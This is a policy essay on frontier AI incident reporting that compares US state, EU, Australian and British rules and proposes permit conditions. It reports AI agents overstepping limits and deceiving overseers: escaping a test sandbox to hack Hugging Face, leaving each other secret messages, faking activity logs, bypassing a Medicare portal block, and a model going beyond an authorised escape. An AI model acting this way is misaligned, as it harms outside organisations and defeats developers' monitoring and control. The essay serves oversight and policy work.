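California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). One of the three is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The law defines such a risk as one in which a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

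New York's RAISE Act now uses the same four categories in almost the same words (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). In California the duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident, but in New York it can begin earlier, when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

The EU's rules come from the AI Act and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. The code sets out how developers can comply with the Act, and most large developers have signed it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists the code's incident types, which include serious cybersecurity breaches.

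| Event | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model's weights, or unauthorised access to them | Only if death or bodily injury results | Only if death or bodily injury results | A serious breach is enough, with no injury |
| Loss of control of the model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No separate category; depends on the result |
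| Cyberattack by the model | Only if the harm is catastrophic, or the attack also fits another category | Only if the harm is catastrophic, or the attack also fits another category | A serious breach is enough |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk is enough, except in a test designed to elicit the deception | Materially increased catastrophic risk is enough, except in a test designed to elicit the deception | No separate category; depends on the result |
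| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if the harm is catastrophic, or a loss of control injures someone | Only if the harm is catastrophic, or a loss of control injures someone | Serious disruption is enough |
| Other harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Property damage only if catastrophic | Property damage only if catastrophic | Serious harm is enough |

Under the American laws, increased risk alone makes an incident reportable only if it involves deception. The EU has no category based on risk alone, but its threshold for harm is much lower, and a cybersecurity breach is reportable on its own.

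The EU's coverage of breaches depends heavily on the code. The Act itself lists harms to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, and does not mention cybersecurity. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, could argue that a breach with no further consequences is not a serious incident. The Act also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could claim that an internal prototype is exempt. It could not claim this for a model already on sale in Europe.

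New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. Under the version that Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes, developers would have reported any of four events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of the weights, or unauthorised access to them;
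- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of the model.

The 2026 amendment replaced this list with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as part of a closer alignment between the two states. Developers have one definition to learn instead of two, but New York's now has the same gaps as California's.

### Three test cases

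Suppose first that thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and nobody is hurt. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. California and New York do not require the developer to report the theft until it results in death or bodily injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, quotes this condition from the final Act. The injury could come a year later, when a warning would be of little use, or never. The EU's code requires the developer to report the theft itself. Waiting for an injury is the clearest defect in the American definition, because a government that heard of the theft promptly could warn likely targets and help find the thieves.

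An agent might enter an outside company's systems during a test and read confidential files. Because nobody was injured, this would not be reportable in California or New York as a catastrophic harm or a loss of control, but it could qualify as deception if the agent also misled its developer. In the EU it would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers the model.

The American laws do better than the EU's when a developer finds that a model has been misleading its monitoring during internal use, for example by altering the records that the safety team reads. California and New York require a report if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. That condition leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. A coding agent that conceals a failed software test probably doesn't meet it, and one that conceals an attempt to copy itself to another computer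 probably does, but many cases will fall between the two. The EU's list has no category for the deception itself, so a European authority might not hear of it until something worse happened.

None of the three laws now covers all of these cases. New York's discarded definition probably would have, since it listed stolen weights, autonomous behaviour and failed controls. An incident would still have counted only if there was evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm.

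### The Hugging Face incident

The second case happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it confined them to an isolated environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a way out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

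The attack consisted of more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

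In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published findings based on the limited access OpenAI gave them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigation covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

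Before that report appeared, Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Snow is a deputy director of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The officials' position was well supported for three of the four categories, since nobody died or was injured and no published account suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The deception category is less clear. The statute's exclusion for evaluations applies only to that category, and only where the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the deception, whereas OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Press accounts describe the exclusion more broadly. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes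 the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

If the agents faked logs that OpenAI relied on for monitoring, that looks like deceiving a developer to subvert its controls. The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The joint attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company is at least some evidence that it did. Officials may have considered this and disagreed, but Snow spoke before the findings about the logs were public. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation and could interpret the law differently.

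Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. The state will start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how many reports companies have filed under the definition.

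OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The notification is consistent with the code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, but it does not prove that the code required it, because OpenAI had good reason to tell regulators either way. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

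Mission Local reports that several other incidents fell outside the definition in California's SB 53. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Kara notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies the agents had breached.

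### Broad and narrow definitions

The case for a broad definition rests on the purpose of the reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators can make better rules later. They say that California will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. If companies had to report only incidents that caused deaths, the government would receive very little of this evidence, and receive it late. The authorities learned a good deal from the Hugging Face attack about how agents behave and how containment fails, and the attack did far less harm than one on a hospital or a power grid would have.

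Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share some of this information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities, even when no one has been hurt (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It is unclear how much the companies actually share, but the agreement makes it difficult for them to argue that such information is too trivial to report when no harm has occurred.

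Supporters of a narrow definition worry about trivial reports. Developers run thousands of agents, which often do things nobody asked for, such as deleting the wrong file or trying a password they found in a document. If every such incident were reportable, a small office would spend its time sorting reports and might miss a serious one. A broad definition can also discourage monitoring, because the companies that watch their agents most closely will find the most to report. Rules that protect companies from penalties based on what they disclose, discussed in the next section, would ease this second problem.

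A flood of reports is probably less of a danger for frontier AI than for other industries. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States. Even if each reported one event a week, the authority would receive about 260 reports a year, which a modest team could read. The definition has to treat connected events as one incident, so that the Hugging Face attack produces one report rather than 17,000. Laboratories could report serious events immediately and minor ones in a periodic summary.

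Legal uncertainty is the stronger objection. Companies that face fines for failing to report need to know what counts, and phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" do not make that clear. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, points to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires American companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report major cyber incidents. Congress left much of the definition of a reportable incident to a federal agency, and in June 2026, four years after the law passed, Khan wrote that it was still not settled. She expects the term "critical safety incident" to cause similar trouble in a federal AI law.

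The cyber law is good evidence that postponing the definition of a reportable incident can postpone the whole duty to report. It is weaker evidence for a narrow definition, because it covers many companies in unrelated industries, and a disruption that is routine for a retailer may be an emergency for a power station. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few and do broadly the same work. California's experience also does not suggest that a narrow definition brings certainty. The legislature wrote the deception category for a small set of extreme events, but its application to the Hugging Face attack is more open to dispute than that of any other category.

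A law can reduce the uncertainty by listing events that a company must report whatever their consequences. An engineer can usually establish whether an outsider has copied the weights, but two honest engineers could disagree about whether the copying has materially increased the risk of 50 deaths, because that requires a forecast. New York's original definition had a good list but attached a risk test to every item, so a company would still have had to make the forecast each time. A list goes out of date, so an authority would need the power to add to it.

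In August OpenAI proposed its own amendment, asking California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". The term covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" would extend it to some near misses. But the monitoring would cover only harm to third parties, not a model that deceives its own developer or the theft of OpenAI's weights. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to prevent models from getting around the developer's internal security controls. Neither request would require companies to report what they find, so the amendment would still have to specify what they must tell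 the state.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) and Fortune (2026) present the request as a reversal, since OpenAI had earlier opposed the law. Diario TI is more cautious, because the company's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom criticised fragmented state regulation but did not mention SB 53 by name. An expert whom Fortune consulted suggested that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That is a fair concern about costly monitoring requirements for small companies. It applies less to companies that can pay for a frontier training run, because they should be monitoring their agents anyway.

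### A definition for permit holders

A training permit needs a definition that covers models still in training. California's SB 53 leaves a gap because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run of that size, but on a literal reading, the model is not a frontier model until the run has passed the threshold. The reporting duty would arguably not cover a model that deceived its developer at the halfway point. A permit can easily avoid this problem by covering every version of a model from the start of the permitted run.

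The definition would then need to settle the following points.

- **Events reportable without proof of harm.** These should include unauthorised copying of the weights, a model's unauthorised entry into systems outside its assigned environment, and a model's disabling or misleading of the developer's monitoring. To keep out trivial cases, the authority could set a minimum level of seriousness for deception, with worked examples.
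- **Tests.** The law should exempt only the behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, and only while it stays within the limits of the test. KQED gives a useful example from Anthropic, where a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so and then went on to reach the wider internet. The requested escape would be exempt, while the further step would be reportable if the researcher had not authorised it.
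- **Near misses.** A workable limit is that a safeguard failed and that only chance, a remaining safeguard or an outsider's intervention prevented serious harm. This would leave out harmless mistakes and attacks that the first line of defence stopped as intended.
- **Harm.** Actual death, serious injury, major damage or disruption of essential services should be reportable even if the event is on no list, as in the EU. A threshold of 50 casualties is far too high for a duty whose purpose is early warning.
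- **Knowledge and cause.** New York's test of reasonable belief is better than waiting for certainty, because it took OpenAI days to connect its own test with the attack on Hugging Face. A company should report when it has good grounds to think that its model was involved, and correct the report later if it was wrong.

A permit could require the holder to report incidents involving any version of the permitted model, wherever they happen, including those that occurred before the company applied. If a company pre-trains a model in Texas and continues training it in Queensland, for example, Australian authorities would learn something important about the model from an escape in Texas.

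## How reports would be made, protected and investigated

An incident report is useful only if people act on it at every stage. The developer has to notice the event, tell the right authority quickly and follow up with a fuller account. Investigators then have to find the cause, and other developers have to hear about it in time to fix the same weakness. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the company gave notice twelve weeks later, in an email to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

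### Detection and first notice

Reporting deadlines generally start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company can avoid them by not looking for incidents. Developers discover incidents mainly through logs, which record the commands an agent runs and the websites it contacts. But developers may not read the logs in time, and agents can falsify them, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident.

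The September policy brief from GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable attribution, so that people can tell whose agent did what. A company under attack may see only traffic from rented servers. If agents carried an identifier that outsiders could check, the company would know whom to call, although an agent that escaped its test environment might no longer carry one. Keeping logs on a machine where agents cannot change them is simpler and would help even if the identifier were missing.

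Some reports will have to come from people other than the developer, including its employees. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. California protects staff who work on risk if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and Kodama and Chen note that large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

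The first notice should be short, because a company that waits until it understands an incident will report late. California asks for the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The table compares the requirements for a first notice. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the others are already in force.

| Law | Deadline for first notice | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
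|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority, such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may pass reports to other parts of government | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York (RAISE Act as amended) | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably close to California's, since New York adopted much of the same text | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
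| EU (AI Act and code of practice) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU gives a company less time to report a cyberattack than a death, which is sensible because other companies can act on a warning about an attack, while establishing that a model contributed to someone's death may take a week. California's 15 days is too long for an ongoing incident. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a known vulnerability and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.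 At that speed, even New York's 72 hours would be too slow to protect the next victim. A permit could require notice within 24 hours if the incident is continuing or exposes a weakness that other organisations share, and within 72 hours otherwise.

California's fine applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face that fine. For a large developer, $1 million is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The EU's percentage-based fine is a more serious threat, and a permit holder could also lose its permission to train.

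Companies object that they would have to report the same event several times. If an agent broke into a hospital network, its developer might have to report to California, New York, the EU and several privacy regulators, just when its engineers should be containing the agent. Most of those reports would contain the same facts, so governments could agree on one form and request further details later. California's law already allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. Legal definitions would still differ, but a developer could send the first notice to every authority and work out afterwards which ones were entitled to it.

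### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where researchers can get aggregated data. When the portal blocked its request for certain information, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

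OpenAI learned of the breach in August during a review it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). It notified the government on 10 September by emailing a public Medicare mailbox that researchers use to report possible vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that staff checked the inbox only once a day. Services Australia, which runs the portal, passed the message to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, and it reached the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, the following weekend. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. The company already knew of the breach by then, though Altman may not have.

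A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. Between six and eleven weeks passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and only better monitoring could have reduced that. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to send the email, depending on when in August it discovered the breach. With a 72-hour deadline, the government would have heard by 3 September at the latest. The last five days were the government's fault, or at least the fault of a system in which a foreign company had no obvious place to send such a notice. A dedicated address staffed at all hours would cost very little.

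Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's failed on all three counts, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites ABC. But no law required OpenAI to tell the government. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that notifying was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian Federal Police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

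The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a Rapid Review of the incident, which made 18 recommendations. The government published and accepted all of them on 10 November. As Piper Alderman explains, they include:

- considering mandatory reports, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents;
- exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities;
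- considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct, which could include an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model.

On the same day, Albanese announced that frontier companies operating in Australia would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", and that a new regulator would enforce the duty with significant penalties. The government has not specified the deadline, which incidents would count or the size of the penalties. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The review's wording suggests that the definition of an incident will include unauthorised access that causes no serious harm, in which case the duty would have covered the Medicare breach.

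In October, the parliamentary committee on AI had asked for a more intrusive measure, with the government placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts could shorten the weeks before an incident is discovered, which a reporting deadline cannot do. They would need access to the relevant logs, most of which are in California, and enough time to read them.

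### Proposals in Britain

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets out a reporting system that could be extended to AI developers. As introduced in November 2025, it would require operators of essential services, large data centres and some technology suppliers to notify their sector's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer would not, unless it also ran a service the bill covers. The government's new clause on inspecting and testing AI companies could close this gap if it also required developers to report, and the bill's two deadlines would suit that duty well.

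The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the AI Security Institute, Britain's testing body, depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. Among the ten gaps it identified is the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents, including near misses, which it wants ministers to address. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with safeguards that apply both during development and after release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A new regulator, separate from the institute, would have legal powers to enforce the requirements.

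This goes further than a 2024 proposal by Tommy Shaffer Shane, who suggested that the technology department build its own capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps starting with a pilot database. A pilot is still a good idea, because officials could test a form and a duty rota with the handful of frontier companies while Parliament debates the bill, and learn which questions the companies cannot answer in 24 hours.

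### The fuller report

The first notice warns people but rarely explains much, so the EU's code requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. That report must trace the chain of events, identify the root cause and describe what the developer has changed or recommends changing. The developer must keep its records for five years. California's law has no similar timetable for a second report.

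Even a long report can mislead if the developer adopts an early theory and writes the rest to fit it. An engineer may conclude that an agent escaped because a server was badly configured and stop there, when the more important question is why the agent tried to leave. It would help to require the developer to list what it does not know and preserve the logs that could answer those questions.

Detailed reports are also dangerous to store. A file explaining how an agent escaped would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services if other companies had not yet fixed the same flaw. Governments do not always protect such material. In January 2024, hackers got into an American government system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although officials found no evidence that they had taken any. Because of this risk, developers should still report incidents but send less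 detail. In a first notice, they can warn that a particular type of isolated test environment has failed without including working attack code, and inspectors can read the technical detail on the developer's own machines.

### Limited-use protection

A company that reports an incident may be giving the authorities evidence for a case against it, so its lawyers will have good reason to keep the report short and to read the definition of an incident narrowly. Limited-use protection weakens this incentive by stopping an authority from penalising a company on the basis of what it reports, though it does not excuse the conduct itself.

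Australia already gives limited-use protection to information that companies report about cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, officials can use what a hacked company tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator to help with the response, but generally not to penalise the company for other breaches of civil law. Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* (2025) notes that the same legislation requires businesses to report ransomware payments within 72 hours. Parliament designed these rules mainly for victims. A frontier developer whose agent breaks into a government website is closer to the intruder's employer than to a victim, so it has a weaker claim to protection, but the public has the same interest in learning what happened.

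The Australian committee's October letter proposed expanding protection for information that frontier companies disclose voluntarily. Its final report extended this to information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. According to Piper Alderman, regulators could not use this information to penalise a company, but they could still investigate independently and penalise it on other evidence. The government's November announcement did not mention limited-use protection, though it accepted the Rapid Review's recommendation to explore it. HeadTopics reports that companies which report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties.

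The word "independently" will cause trouble. Suppose a developer reports that its agent entered a bank's network, and the regulator then demands the logs, which it would not have known to request without the report. If the law protects the logs as well, a company could make almost any evidence unusable by reporting it first. If the law protects only the words of the report, the company gains less from reporting, because the logs may be enough to prove the case. The narrower protection is better because logs exist whether or not anyone reports, and victims and police need them. The law should encourage the explanation that only the developer's staff can give, including their doubts and mistakes.

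Even narrow protection weakens accountability somewhat. An admission that managers had ignored three warnings might be the best evidence of negligence, but the regulator could not use it. To limit this, the law could withdraw protection from reports that are late, false or knowingly incomplete, and exclude deliberate wrongdoing altogether. It should also let the regulator act on a report for safety reasons, since the regulator must be able to respond when it learns that an AI agent is out of control.

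GovAI would pilot safe harbours, rules that shield companies from specified legal consequences, to encourage candid and early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also supports safe harbours from liability. For a voluntary scheme, it proposes that developers pay a deposit and recover it in stages if they take part in good faith. A permit could require a similar deposit, which would give companies a reason to report failures the regulator hasn't discovered, but it would have to be very large to influence a frontier developer.

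### What aviation does differently

In American aviation, separate bodies handle confidential reporting and accident investigation. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and nearly flew into a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

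The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but many pilots did not trust a body that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), because it has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and near misses to it. NASA's analysts read the reports, call the sender if they need more detail, and remove anything that identifies the sender. They then issue alerts and add the reports to a public database. The system has collected more than two million reports and receives roughly 100,000 a year.

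The legal protection is limited. The FAA may not use an ASRS report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the penalty if the person acted inadvertently, reported within 10 days and has no recent violations. Pilots therefore have a clear reason to report, and the FAA can still penalize deliberate violations.

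The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency with about 400 staff, investigates aviation accidents. Operators must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The board can compel evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or order changes. It brings in technical experts from the airline and the manufacturer, excludes their lawyers and insurers, and writes the findings itself. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Since 1967, the board has investigated more than 150,000 aviation accidents and issued over 15,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport.

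The equivalent for frontier AI would be a confidential channel for individual engineers, run by a body that cannot punish them or their employer. It would operate alongside mandatory company reports and a separate investigator for serious incidents. The Commons committee's plan to keep the regulator separate from the AI Security Institute would allow this in Britain, because the institute could receive the confidential reports. In Australia, the proposed regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, and the more closely they work together, the less engineers will trust the institute to keep their reports confidential.

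Aviation is a weaker model in some other respects. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name and flight number from a report hides a pilot's identity well. There are so few frontier laboratories that anyone in the industry could identify one from a description of its test environment. ASRS also protects individuals who might lose their livelihoods, whereas a mandatory AI report would come from a company that can afford a fine and employs lawyers to weigh that fine against the harm candid reporting could do to the company. Investigators also understand how an aircraft's wing works far better than anyone understands why a model attacks a website.

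The figures also do not measure how many accidents the system prevents. Better engines, navigation and training also made flying much safer over the same decades. Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, so its totals do not show how often errors happen. The two million reports are, however, good evidence that people will disclose mistakes in large numbers when a trusted outsider receives the report and the law offers some protection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main design decisions.

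### Who investigates

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited in two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit group. It first invited them for two days on site, then extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material that it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which, it acknowledged, have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One team member, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. The team still uncovered facts about the incident that the public had not known. A permanent body with legal powers could have stayed until it had answered its questions.

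GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require an independent investigation even when a developer has reported an incident. GovAI thinks the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. A mandatory scheme would need rules on who chooses the investigators, what they may see and who can stop them from publishing.

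In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by METR and three other research groups, but OpenAI partly controls their access. It can choose which employees Apollo Research interviews and withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Transluce can examine only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. METR had argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, calls the arrangement a long way from independent. The lawsuit is a reason for some caution about the magazine's tone, but the restrictions it describes come from the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, but aviation investigators also handle manufacturers' secrets, and manufacturers do not decide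 which engineers they may question.

Another objection is that governments lack the people to investigate these incidents. An incident involving hundreds of agents takes specialists to investigate, and the frontier companies want to hire them too. IAPS argues that a regulatory scheme needs proper government resources, which a permit fee could help pay for. An investigation body could employ a small permanent team and call in cleared specialists from universities and AI safety institutes for serious incidents. Australia's Cyber Security Act has already created a Cyber Incident Review Board to carry out no-fault reviews of major cyberattacks. Adding AI specialists to that board would be quicker than building a new agency, as long as its remit covered incidents in which nobody outside the company is attacked, such as a model deceiving its developer.

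### Lessons for other developers and publication

GovAI also recommends that developers plan fixes for the failures, that someone check they made them, and that the lessons be shared across the industry. Checking is easy to neglect because the developer may have replaced both the model and the test environment by the time a final report arrives. The regulator could require the developer to repeat the original test under the new safeguards and report the result.

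Lessons can go to other developers well before they go to the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for promptly getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors". A developer outside the forum would miss the warnings its members share, as TWA's pilots missed United's, so the authority should send urgent warnings to every permit holder. It would also have to decide how much detail to include, since a warning that helps a rival fix its test environment may reveal how the first company trains its agents.

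The strongest objection to confidential reporting is that governments and companies could keep the public ignorant of serious failures. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to his complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

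There are so few companies that California's anonymised annual summaries will do little to protect them, and the summaries will also tell the public little because they combine the incidents. A better rule would keep a report confidential while the weakness remains open and then require a published summary that names the developer, say 90 days after the first notice. Extensions would be allowed only if publication would still help an attacker. Companies would lose some of the confidentiality that encourages candour, but they would still be protected against penalties based on their own words. The people whose systems the agent entered would learn which company developed it.

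## How a compute reserve would work

A compute reserve could give medical researchers or bushfire modellers time on a permit holder's machines. Australia's government has asked large providers for something similar since March 2026, though no Australian law requires it. Nobody has settled how much capacity a company would have to provide, what kind, at what price or to whom. Depending on those terms, a reserve at a very large site could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

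### What Australia has proposed

In its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), the Australian Government asks providers of large-scale compute to support research and innovation. These include hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and neoclouds (newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips). One way they can do this is to give Australian start-ups, innovative small businesses, researchers and not-for-profits access to compute "on favourable terms". The government did not specify what percentage of compute to set aside, what to charge for it, or who should allocate it. Falling short of the expectations is not illegal, but an energy-intensive project that does so loses priority in federal regulatory assessments.

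A developer that installs its own chips in a leased data hall and uses them all itself may not count as a "provider" of compute. A permit condition would remove that doubt by binding the developer whether or not it sells computing time.

Industry reacted warmly. Hickin (2026), head of the government's National AI Centre, writes in *Australia's expectations for data centres* that businesses support the direction and that cheaper access is perhaps the most direct benefit for Australian firms. The Tech Council of Australia, a lobby group, called the commitment a "significant signal", according to techpartner.news' *Govt introduces expectations for new data centre developments*. W.Media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres* reports that Data Centres Australia, which represents operators, broadly welcomed the expectations but had concerns about scope, implementation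 and regulatory clarity. These reactions are weak evidence of how the industry would receive a binding reserve, because a company loses little by supporting a request that specifies no amount.

The government now plans to replace the expectations with mandatory standards. PM&C's September consultation paper lists investment in local capability, skills, research and innovation among the conditions for AI training, separately from the requirements for large data centres. Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) adds that the government is concerned that Australia could host the training while the intellectual property and economic benefits go offshore.

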